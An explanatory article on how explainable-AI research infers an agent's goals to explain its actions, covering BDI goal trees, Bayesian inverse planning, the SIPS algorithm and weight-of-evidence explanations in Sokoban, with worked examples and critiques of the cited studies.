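# Explaining an agent's actions by inferring its goals

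## What it means to explain an action by a goal

Explaining an action by a goal means naming the outcome the agent was pursuing. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a game player, a robot, or a language model that uses tools. People explain each other's actions this way every day. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, have built methods that do the same for machines. A few machines store their goals in a form that anyone can look up. For the rest, someone has to infer the goals from evidence, and the methods differ mainly in the evidence they use and what they compute from it.

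### Two answers to one "why?"

A self-driving car stops at a crossing. One bystander says it stopped because pedestrians had stepped into the road, and another says it stopped so as not to run them over. This example comes from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which calls an explanation mechanistic if it follows the pattern "x happened because y happened" and teleological if it refers to a purpose (x happened in order to bring about y).

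The two answers are compatible because a teleological explanation is also causal. A calculation that driving on would turn out worse caused the car to stop. The advantage of a teleological explanation is that it still applies when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so her intention predicts where she will end up better than any fact about the route does.

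The state is the situation in which the agent chooses, described in whatever detail a method uses. When the car stops, the state might contain the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians, or only the fact that somebody is in the way. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. It can be random, in which case researchers write it as P(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. If the car brakes 99 times out of 100 in this state, then P(brake|s) = 0.99. Engineers often produce a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. The reward function is the rule that sets those numbers, and training adjusts the policy towards collecting as much reward as possible.

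Say the reward is −1 for every second until the car arrives and −1,000 for hitting somebody. The rest of the trip takes 60 seconds, stopping adds 10, and driving on carries a 20% risk of a collision. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Ignoring whatever a collision does to the journey time, the two Q-values are:

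Q(s, brake) = −60 − 10 = −70

Q(s, drive on) = −60 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −260

Braking has the higher total, so a well-trained car brakes. This is a weak explanation, though, because a passenger couldn't learn from the totals what the stop was for. They would be the same if the expected loss of 200 came from the risk of denting a parked lorry.

Explaining an action by a goal supplies the missing outcome. The usual procedure starts with a list of candidate goals, each an outcome or a reward function. For the car, these could be arriving soon, sparing the pedestrians, or letting a passenger out. The explainer then scores each candidate in the state where the agent acted and uses the scores to explain the action. For example, the car braked because that kept the pedestrians safe, although it delayed the car by ten seconds.

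In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) apply this procedure to agents whose program nobody can inspect. A person lists desires that the agent might have and checks them against records of its behaviour. Where the agent shows no apparent intention, the person can propose more desires. This step matters because the procedure cannot identify a goal that nobody has listed. The researchers also warn that reading purposes into an opaque agent easily becomes anthropomorphism, so they want numbers that others can verify.

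### What a score can measure

The word "score" can refer to at least three different quantities. Goal probability is the probability, given the evidence, that the agent has a particular goal. Attainment probability is the probability that a goal will come about from a given state, whether or not the agent is aiming at it. Action contribution is how much the chosen action improves the prospects of a goal compared with a stated baseline, such as another action.

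Buying a lottery ticket shows how goal probability, attainment probability and action contribution differ. Almost everyone who buys a ticket hopes to win money, so the goal probability of "win the jackpot" is high, perhaps 95%. The attainment probability is tiny, say one in ten million. The action contribution depends on the baseline. Buying the ticket raises the buyer's chance from zero to one in ten million compared with not buying one, but doesn't raise it compared with buying a ticket with different numbers.

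"He bought the lottery ticket to get rich" is a good explanation even though he is unlikely to win. An explainer who ranked goals by how likely they were to be achieved would miss it and rank other outcomes higher. For example, if the lottery gives part of its takings to charity, some of the buyer's money will almost certainly reach a charity, which is much more likely than if he hadn't bought a ticket, yet he may never have thought about the charity.

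The wording of the goal also matters. A typical lottery ticket returns less on average than it costs, so buying one raises the buyer's chance of becoming rich but lowers their expected wealth. Whether the purchase "serves the goal of money" therefore depends on whether that goal means becoming rich or increasing expected wealth.

To infer how probable a goal is from how much an action contributes to it, an explainer must assume something about how the agent chooses, for instance that it plans well. Even then, several goals may fit the same behaviour. From the pavement, a car braking for pedestrians can look the same as one braking to let a passenger out.

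### How people explain what others do

People make these attributions without computing anything, and psychologists have studied when they do so. According to *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005), people explain behaviour that seems unintentional by citing causes, as they would for a physical event. When behaviour seems intentional, about 80% of their explanations cite the agent's reasons, typically something the agent wanted or believed. The rest cite the background of those reasons (Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly) or whatever made the action possible (a player hit her free throws because she had practised all week).

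An explanation can mention a desire without being teleological. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson compare two sentences, "Anne studied all night for a test because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well." Anne chose to study in light of that desire, but nobody chooses to be nervous in order to get a good mark. When people give a reason for an action, they assume that the agent was aware of the reason and that it made the action sensible. Rightly or wrongly, they make the same assumptions when they explain a machine's action by a goal.

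The 80% figure needs some care here, because whoever explains a machine is looking on from outside. In the first of six studies by Malle and colleagues, 139 students recalled behaviour that they had tried to explain, both their own and other people's. For their own intentional acts they gave on average 1.31 reasons and 0.62 background factors. For other people's they gave 0.70 reasons and 1.14 background factors. (These students used more background explanations than participants in the team's earlier work, and in most of the other five studies observers too cited reasons more often than background.)

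When observers gave reasons, they also leaned towards desires, with 0.74 desires against 0.32 beliefs, while people explaining themselves leaned towards beliefs. Malle and colleagues suggest that desires are easier to infer from outside because they often follow from general social rules and show in how people move, whereas beliefs can be quite idiosyncratic. If that is right, an outside explainer would naturally cite a goal first.

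People also explain the behavior of machines this way. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 participants explain, in their own words, how a vehicle behaved in short driving scenes, and had 382 others rate the explanations. The participants referred to the mental states of autonomous vehicles as readily as to those of human drivers, and the more teleological an explanation seemed, the better the raters thought it was. They rated teleological explanations well above counterfactual ones. However, the prompt for the counterfactual explanations asked how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently, which gave participants little reason to mention purposes. The ratings are also evidence of which explanations people like, not of whether the car had the goal in question.

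### An agent with its goals on file

An explainer can look up the goal of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because programmers build this kind of agent around explicit beliefs about the world, explicit goals and a library of plans. The design is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning. A goal tree shows how the plans are related. Its leaves are actions, and every node above them is a goal. For some goals, the agent must carry out all the branches, often in a fixed order. For others, it picks one branch, which may have a condition that must hold first.

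Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues illustrate this in *Why Bad Coffee?* with Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The kitchen has a machine that makes bad coffee for free but requires a staff card, either Jo's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has good pod coffee, also free, but it is available only when Ann is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee, but Jo needs money to buy it.

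*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes an agent that fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. The explanation of why the agent fetched its own card includes six factors, but the explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's includes only two.

| Factor in the full answer | Where it comes from | Still there for "instead of a colleague's card?" |
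|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | A goal above the action in the tree | No |
| Belief: it had its own card | The condition for fetching that card | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card was available | The condition for the kitchen branch | No |
| Belief: Ann was not in her office | The failed condition that ruled out the office branch | No |
| Preference: its own card over a colleague's | Both were possible, and the agent took its own | Yes |
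| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Both were possible, and the agent chose the kitchen | No |

The algorithm lists a desire for kitchen coffee rather than for coffee in general. It leaves out any goal at which the agent only picks a branch, because the branch it picked is more informative.

The algorithm can look up everything it needs except, in part, the agent's preferences, which it infers. Because the agent could have gone to the shop and did not, the algorithm concludes that the agent valued kitchen coffee more. Programmers can replace that inference by writing quality, price and distance into the tree, as Winikoff and colleagues do. The agent can then explain that it settled for poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer, even though quality matters most to it.

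People who ask "why X?" often mean "why X and not Y?" Winikoff uses the alternative to filter the explanation. A goal that lies above both actions in the tree cannot explain the choice between them, so the algorithm drops it and keeps what bears on the choice from the point where the two paths split. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the answer omits the goal, Ann and the shop, and includes only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the asker names no alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for every action that could have replaced X.

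How many factors the filter removes depends on the alternative action. If the question is why the agent fetched its card instead of setting off for the shop, the two paths split at the top of the tree, and by Winikoff's definitions the filter keeps all six factors, including the desire for kitchen coffee. A goal helps to explain why an agent chose one action over another only when the two actions serve different goals.

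The agent has the goal of getting kitchen coffee because its program is executing that branch of the tree, so goal probability is fixed at one. The tree contains no attainment probability, even though plans can fail. If Ann leaves for a meeting while Jo is on his way to her office, he goes to the shop instead, and the explanation of that trip includes the failed attempt. The tree represents action contribution as all-or-nothing, through links between actions. For example, going to the kitchen is for getting coffee because the agent has to be in the kitchen before it can use the machine.

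Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew.

A survey by Winikoff gave less clear results. He analysed 104 of 161 responses from participants who read six scenes about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. Participants who read contrastive explanations reported more trust than those who read full ones. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But when all participants compared the two versions directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenes and the full one in two others,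 and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

In one scene where the full explanation did better than the contrastive one, the robot turns a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula. This makes sense as an answer to why it did not toss the pancake, but Winikoff suspects that participants were not wondering about that. The full explanation added that the first side was ready.

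Trust did not differ significantly between people who read either version of the explanations and people who read none. In two scenes, those who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who read none. Winikoff guesses that long or complicated explanations put people off.

The wording of the test material suggests other possibilities. All six full explanations mention a goal and none of the six contrastive ones does, so the survey cannot separate the effect of naming a goal from the effect of length. Two of the full explanations also give the drone's task as guiding a first responder, though in those scenes it was delivering supplies. This error alone could reduce trust somewhat.

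Two earlier surveys by Winikoff and colleagues give more direct evidence of what a goal adds to an explanation. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of how someone in Jo's position got coffee. They ranked "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" below explanations that gave specific preferences. This is unsurprising, since they already knew from the scenario that he wanted coffee. In the second, about a software assistant, respondents favoured explanations that combined preferences, beliefs and desires, and including a preference was most strongly associated with a high ranking.

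All of this depends on a tree that somebody wrote. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer "why X rather than Y?" for BDI agents using the agents' plans and a trace of their execution. They note that these agents' decisions can be hard to interpret from behaviour alone. An agent with a trained policy usually has no such plans. Winikoff suggests modelling the observed behaviour of such agents and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them on that basis. The goal is then a hypothesis with a probability below one.

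## Ranking a walker's destinations by assuming it plans well

An observer who can list an agent's possible goals can work out how probable each one is by inverse planning. Planning goes from a goal to actions. In inverse planning, the observer predicts how an agent with each goal would tend to act, then favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason this way when they watch a figure move through a simple maze.

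### Three destinations

A walker stands at (0,0) on a grid of streets and is heading for A at (3,0), B at (0,3) or C at (2,2). At first, the observer considers the three equally probable. Each step adds 1 to the length of a route. To keep the arithmetic short, the observer compares only two moves at each corner, right and up, although a walker who goes the wrong way can turn back later.

If the walker always took a shortest route, one step right would rule out B completely. That assumption is too strict, because a single moment of absent-mindedness would eliminate the true destination for good. Most work on inverse planning assumes instead that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

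P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

Here g is the goal, Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s for an agent with that goal, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ the agent could take. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

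There are two common ways to calculate Q. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, assume that the agent will keep making occasional mistakes, so Q is an ordinary Q-value. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use the estimated cost of the shortest route that begins with the action. The walker's Q is minus that cost, because the shortest route is easier to work out by hand.

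If the walker wants to reach A, starting right leads to a route of 3 steps. Starting up leads to a route of 5, because the walker has to come back down. With β = 1:

P(right | A) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.881

For B the costs are reversed, so the probability of going right is 0.119. For C it is 0.5, because either move can begin a four-step route.

Bayes' rule turns these predictions about actions into probabilities of goals:

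P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

P(g) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. The observer divides each candidate's result by the total, so that the goal probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the walker goes right. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the observer divides 0.881, 0.119 and 0.5 by their sum, 1.5, and gets 0.587 for A, 0.079 for B and 0.333 for C. After a second step right, the observer multiplies these probabilities by 0.881, 0.119 and 0.5, divides by the new total, and gets 0.746 for A, 0.014 for B and 0.240 for C.

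The table shows what happens with other values of β, and what happens if the walker turns up after two steps right.

| β | One step right (A, B, C) | Two steps right (A, B, C) | Two right, then one up (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.487, 0.179, 0.333 | 0.624, 0.084, 0.292 | 0.379, 0.139, 0.482 |
| 1 | 0.587, 0.079, 0.333 | 0.746, 0.014, 0.240 | 0.284, 0.038, 0.677 |
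| 2 | 0.655, 0.012, 0.333 | 0.794, <0.001, 0.206 | 0.066, 0.001, 0.933 |

A higher β makes each move stronger evidence of the destination. An observer with β = 2 is nearly sure of C once the walker turns upward, while one with β = 0.5 still gives A a probability of more than a third. After two steps right, though, no value of β could have made the destination certain. Even if the walker never makes mistakes, C keeps a probability of 0.2, because (2,0) is also on a shortest route to C.

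The first step also shows how goal probability differs from action contribution. Going right brought the walker one step closer to C, yet C's probability stayed at a third. An action raises the probability of a goal only if it was likelier under that goal than it was on average across the candidates, and here that average was also 0.5. (How much likelier an action is under one goal than another determines its weight of evidence, which one method uses to explain moves in a puzzle game.)

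A destination missing from the list, such as a bench at (5,0), gets zero probability. Adding destinations helps only up to a point, because more than one reward function can provably fit an agent's behaviour, even when that behaviour is completely known.

### Aliens in a maze

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a circle moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The letters A and B marked the two right-hand corners, and C was in one of four other places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap the circle could pass through. Participants read that each circle was a member of an intelligent alien species heading for a goal. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be the goal. The experiment used 99 animations.

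The researchers compared these ratings with the output of four models. They introduce the idea behind three of them with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she is just behaving erratically, perhaps she has changed her mind about where to go, or perhaps she has finished an errand and is off to the next thing. Each possibility corresponds to a different assumption about goals:

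- The fixed-goal model gives the agent one destination from start to finish and treats every detour as noise.
- The changing-goal model allows the agent to switch destination after any step, with a probability that the researchers can adjust.
- The subgoal model allows the agent to visit one intermediate place on the way to its final destination.

Under the fourth model, a simple heuristic, the agent's goal is probably whatever it most recently moved towards, regardless of the rest of its path.

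Two more experiments used the same kind of maze. In one, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

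| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it heading now? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Where was it heading earlier? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which route will it take next? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does almost as well as the best model in the first row because most paths headed fairly directly towards one letter, so the last move usually pointed the same way as the whole path. The cases where the wall had a gap are the informative ones. If the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its last few steps suited both equally. An alien heading for B would have saved time by going through the gap. The heuristic missed this because the evidence lay several steps back. If the alien then stepped towards B, people switched to B at once. The changing-goal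 model switched too, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

The fixed-goal and subgoal models failed to match people's judgments about earlier moments in a path. Both models assume one final destination, so they produced the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers varied from point to point.

The prediction task was designed to prompt people to infer subgoals. Someone could explain any path exactly by inventing a string of subgoals. Bayes' rule limits this because more complicated goals have a lower prior probability, so a subgoal has to explain enough of the path to make up for that. A large detour is enough evidence, as are several paths from different starting points that all pass through the same square, but a small detour that could be an accident is not. People's predictions followed the same pattern. For example, they expected the alien to repeat a detour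 when no wall accounted for it, but not when it had been going around a wall.

Different models matched people's ratings best in different experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because people infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself. As some evidence for this, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment, without using any human ratings. In every experiment, the model that made the paths most probable was also the one that matched people best.

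In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted the aliens' paths best with β = 0.5, while the best values for the other three models, fitted to the same paths, were 2 or more. The fixed-goal model treated every change of direction as a mistake, so it fitted better when the alien was assumed to be more careless. A low estimate of β can therefore mean that the agent acts erratically or that the explainer's idea of its goals is too simple.

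The exact value of β mattered less for how well the model matched people. In the 2007 study, which used nearly the same task, the fixed-goal model's correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 as Baker and colleagues varied β from 0.25 to 4. This is partly because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and is a poor measure of whether the model is as confident as people are.

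These experiments are good evidence that people judge goals by assuming rational planning, at least in mazes, but not that their judgements are correct. The researchers had drawn the aliens' paths, so the aliens had no actual goals. The participants also knew from the instructions that they were watching intelligent beings, and in the first two experiments they could see all the possible destinations. Someone explaining an unfamiliar machine often doesn't know whether it is intelligent or what its possible goals are.

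### Agents that plan only partway

The Boltzmann rule treats an agent's mistakes as independent errors in individual moves. It assumes that the walker knows the best route at every corner but sometimes fails to take it. Real agents more often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead, and then their mistakes come in long runs. For example, someone might walk to the airport bus, discover that her passport is at home, and walk back. The rule would treat each step toward the bus stop as a separate mistake, although they all resulted from one failure to plan ahead.

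*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of agent directly. The agent plans for a random length of time, carries out the plan it has so far, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. In most of the paper's tests, the agent examined 38 possible situations on average before it stopped planning.

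The search is also imperfect. The agent scores each situation it could examine next by adding the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−score/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise. This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but here the randomness affects which situations the agent examines while planning, and the agent follows the resulting plan exactly.

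Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), infers goals by running this planner many times. It starts with a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a candidate goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to hypotheses whose plans predicted the movement and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops weak ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that now looks close, or revise a plan from around the point where the agent departed from it. A goal's probability is its hypotheses' share of the total weight.

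Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze with three gems, where some gems are behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one example, the agent picks up a key, walks past a second key, and unlocks a door. It then turns back for the second key, which it needs to reach the blue gem. SIPS at first rated the yellow gem most likely, then switched to blue when the agent turned back. People who watched the same path made similar judgments, and their ratings correlated with those of SIPS at 0.99.

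In another example, the agent fails to reach a blue gem behind two doors. It ignores two keys at the bottom of the maze and spends its only key on the first door, which leaves it no way to reach the gem. SIPS still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent with that goal that plans only a few steps ahead is quite likely to head straight for the gem and waste the key. In the terms used for the lottery ticket, the blue gem's attainment probability had fallen to zero while its goal probability was high.

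Methods that assume the agent can always succeed have trouble when it fails. One such method compares the agent's path with the best plan for each goal. After the failure, it went back to rating all three gems as equally likely. On a different failed path, it chose the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still get.

The main comparison was with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses observed choices to estimate a probability for each candidate reward or value function. For this baseline, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used one reward function per gem and the Boltzmann rule for actions, much as in the walker example. Across ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlation with average human judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the baseline. On the path where the agent turned back for the second key, the baseline still favoured the yellow gem, because the Boltzmann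 rule treats undoing earlier moves as fairly likely to be noise.

The better model of planning may not explain all of this gap. The baseline discounts the future, multiplying a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. A step in the wrong direction delays arrival by two steps, so if reaching the gem is worth 1, the mistake lowers the Q-value by at most 0.19, compared with 2 for the walker. Even with β = 5, the value used for the comparison with people, the baseline gives an agent with one good and one bad direction at least a 28% chance of going the wrong way, compared with 12% for the walker. Discounting also biased the baseline towards the nearest gem early on, which wouldn't happen if each step had a fixed cost. A baseline with fixed step costs would have been a fairer test. The human sample was also tiny, with eight people according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

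Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first in the gem maze and three other settings: a taxi carrying a passenger, an agent spelling words with blocks, and a hacker attacking servers. Three quarters of the way through the agent's actions, SIPS was right 74% of the time in the gem maze, 67% for the taxi, 91% for the word speller and 87% for the hacker. The baseline beat SIPS only for the taxi, at 92%. In the gem maze and the hacker setting, the baseline did no better than guessing, because it could not calculate usable Q-values for so many states. It also took 154 seconds per step in the gem maze, compared with 0.86 seconds for SIPS.

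A second version of the baseline saw the agent's paths in advance and focused its calculations on the states in them. This avoids the problem of too many states but isn't possible in real use. At that point, this version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four settings, though SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability, for example 0.90 against 0.45 with the words. The method based on best plans was also generally more accurate than SIPS, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation. So the main advantages of SIPS are that it can handle failure and is fast enough to use while the agent is still acting. The accuracy figures hardly measure how well it handles failure, because most of the test settings didn't allow irreversible failure.

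The inefficient test paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which gave it some advantage. When five people controlled the agent instead, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the word-spelling task. This is encouraging because SIPS had no information about how those people plan. Its lowest accuracy was 43%, on word-spelling agents that judged their progress so crudely that they behaved almost randomly.

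### When the list is too long to search

SIPS still needs someone to supply the candidate goals, and there were never more than 20 of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly removed this restriction in 2024 with Open-Ended SIPS, which proposes goals as it observes the agent's actions. They tested it on the block-spelling task, but the goal could now be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks available, there were between 145 and 807 possible words.

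Open-Ended SIPS proposes likely words that complete the letters the agent has already stacked. It then uses inverse planning to rule out words that would make the agent's moves wasteful. In one scenario, the likely words were "make", "fake" and "take" until the agent put the m on top of the f, which somebody spelling "make" or "fake" would have little reason to do. People and Open-Ended SIPS both shifted towards "take", while a version that only completed words did not.

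A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 such scenarios and typed their guesses. The researchers scored each model by how much its probabilities overlapped with the average human guesses, from 0 to 1. Open-Ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many hypotheses it kept. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the model's settings to match people. Two other results are more telling. The best match came from keeping only two hypotheses at a time, and the model made some of the same mistakes as people. In a scenario designed to mislead, both people and the model kept favoring "atom" and "custom" after the early moves had suggested them.

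Proposing goals this way makes a long list manageable, but the proposals still come from a dictionary. If the agent were only trying to build the tallest possible tower, Open-Ended SIPS would still explain its moves as an attempt to spell a word.

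## Showing which moves support a goal in Sokoban

Inverse planning gives each goal a probability, but a user may also want to know which of the agent's moves support that probability. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target cells in a warehouse and cannot pull them. The player has to stand above a box to push it down, so the player's position can reveal a plan before any box has moved.

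Goal recognition means working out an agent's goal from its actions. A goal recogniser receives the rules of the environment, the starting position, a list of candidate goals and the moves so far, and returns a probability for each goal. In Sokoban, a candidate goal might be "box 1 on target 3". The run is unfinished, so the recogniser has to rank targets that no box has reached yet.

### Ranking the targets

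Mirroring is a goal recognition algorithm that measures how far the agent has strayed from the best route to each goal. It relies on a planner, a program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions. The planner starts by finding the best route from the starting position to each goal. After every move, it finds the best way to finish from where the agent is now, and the algorithm joins this to the moves the agent has already made. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, score each goal by dividing one cost by the other:

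score(g) = cost of the best route to g / cost of the best route to g that includes the observed moves

A goal's score stays at 1 while the agent could be on a best route to it, and falls when the agent wastes a move. Dividing each score by the total gives the goals' probabilities.

The walker on the grid steps right from (0,0). A and C both score 1, because the step lies on a shortest route to each. The route to B grows from 3 steps to 5, so B scores 0.6. Mirroring then gives probabilities of 0.385 for A, 0.385 for C and 0.231 for B, which are closer together than the 0.587, 0.333 and 0.079 from the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Mirroring also rates A and C equally, although a step right should favour A, because someone heading for A had only one good move, while someone heading for C could just as well have gone up.

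Running the planner for every goal after every move is slow. Vered and Kaminka save time by skipping the planner when the latest move still fits the leading goal, and by permanently dropping a goal if the agent turns more than 120 degrees away from the route to it. In a simulated 3D space with about ten candidate goals, these changes cut the average planning time from 105 seconds to 36 and raised the share of cases where the true goal ranked first from 20% to 40%. That is well above chance, but the recogniser still ranked a wrong goal first more often than not, so even a good explanation of its ranking will often justify the wrong goal.

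*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) describes Goal Recognition as Q-Learning, a method that does the heavy computation in advance and doesn't need hand-written rules for the environment. It trains one Q-function per goal, which is a table of Q-values for an agent rewarded only for reaching that goal. The reward is 100, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. After 500 practice runs per goal, the recogniser only has to look up the observed moves in each table.

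The simplest way to use the tables is to add up the Q-values of the observed moves for each goal and choose the goal with the highest total. However, a nearby goal can score well even when the agent moves directly away from it. In the walker's grid, with fully trained tables, the step right has a Q-value of 81 for A, which is three steps away. It would have the same Q-value for a bench at (−1,0), because a walker who steps right and then turns back also reaches the bench in three steps. The total therefore partly measures how easily the agent could reach a goal, which is closer to attainment probability than to goal probability.

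Amado and colleagues also compared each move with the alternatives. They turned each table into a policy that chooses actions in proportion to their Q-values, then measured how far that policy differed from what the agent did. They tested both measures on stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and a grid, but not on Sokoban, with ten problems per task and four candidate goals per problem. When all the moves were visible, comparing policies identified the true goal every time. When only 10% were visible, it identified the true goal in 8 of the 10 block problems. An established recogniser that uses a planner included the true goal in 9 of those 10, but only a quarter of the goals it named were right, because it often returned several goals tied for first place.

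Comparing policies was less reliable when the agent made mistakes. The researchers inserted two bad moves into each run, forcing the agent to backtrack, and hid half of the moves. On the block problems, comparing policies then found the true goal only 5 times out of 10, while adding up Q-values found it 9 times.

### Weighing a move

None of these rankings tells a user which moves were responsible for it. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, address this with a measure that they take from the statistician I. J. Good. The weight of evidence of a move is the logarithm of how much more probable the move is under one goal than under another:

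weight(g over g′) = ln [ P(move | g) / P(move | g′) ]

A positive weight supports g, a negative one supports g′, and a weight of zero means that the move does not help to choose between them. The grid example gave a step right a probability of 0.881 for a walker heading for A, 0.5 for C and 0.119 for B. The weights are therefore:

A over C: ln(0.881 / 0.5) = 0.57

A over B: ln(0.881 / 0.119) = 2.00

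One step right is modest evidence that the walker wants A rather than C, and much stronger evidence that it wants A rather than B.

Weights add up over a run. After two steps right, A leads C by 1.13 and B by 4.00. If the walker then moves up, that move has a weight of −2.00 for A over C, so the total falls to −0.87 and C takes the lead. A good answer to "why C rather than A?" would therefore mention the move up and leave out the steps right, which count against C.

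Here the agent's actions explain why the recogniser inferred a particular goal. This is the reverse of a programmer looking up a coffee-fetching agent's goal to explain its action.

Alshehri and colleagues depart slightly from Good's definition by scoring each move as the logarithm of the ratio between the two goals' probabilities after that move. If the goals started out equally probable, this score is the total weight of all the moves so far rather than the weight of the latest move. The difference matters in their example, in which an agent crosses a grid with three possible destinations and Mirroring supplies the probabilities. The first four moves suit all three destinations. The fifth takes the agent past the turning for destination 1, and the eighth is a turn towards destination 2 and away from destination 3.

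| Move | Score for 2 over 1 | Weight the move adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

(The scores match a shortest route of six steps to destination 1, which each of these moves lengthens by two. The paper gives the first score as 0.28.)

The method answers "why this goal?" with the highest-scoring move. For destination 2 that is the eighth move, so the explanation is that the agent moved up. This is a good reason for choosing 2 over 3, because no earlier move distinguished between them. But it is the weakest of the four moves as a reason for choosing 2 over 1, and the fifth move added almost twice as much support.

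This will happen often. If the agent follows a shortest route to the predicted goal, each new move either raises Mirroring's score against another goal or leaves it unchanged, so the last move always has the highest score, sometimes tied with earlier moves.

To answer "why not that goal?", the method picks the move with the lowest score among those made after the rejected goal had fallen behind. Here the running total works well, because the lowest score marks where the agent first left the route to that goal. For destination 1, this is the fifth move. The planner then finds a route to destination 1 from the position just before that move, and the explanation includes the first step of that route. The answer is that the agent went right, but would have gone up if it had been heading for destination 1. For destination 3, the answer is that the agent went up, but would have gone right if it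 had been heading there.

A move that the agent did not make can still be compatible with the predicted goal. The contrast shows that an agent heading for destination 3 would have gone right instead of up. But going right would not have proved that the agent was heading there, because it could also have been the start of a roundabout route to destination 2.

Producing explanations added between 1.5% and 45% to recognition time in eight standard test domains. The planner, which finds these unmade moves, accounted for at least 70% of the added time.

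### Which moves people point to

Alshehri and colleagues based the method on how people justify their guesses. They showed 36 people 18 unfinished Sokoban runs and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. A third of the participants explained why they had favoured a goal, a third explained why they had not favoured the others, and the rest did both. The researchers collected 864 explanations and kept 828 after removing careless ones. They also analysed 132 predictions by professional commentators on the strategy game StarCraft.

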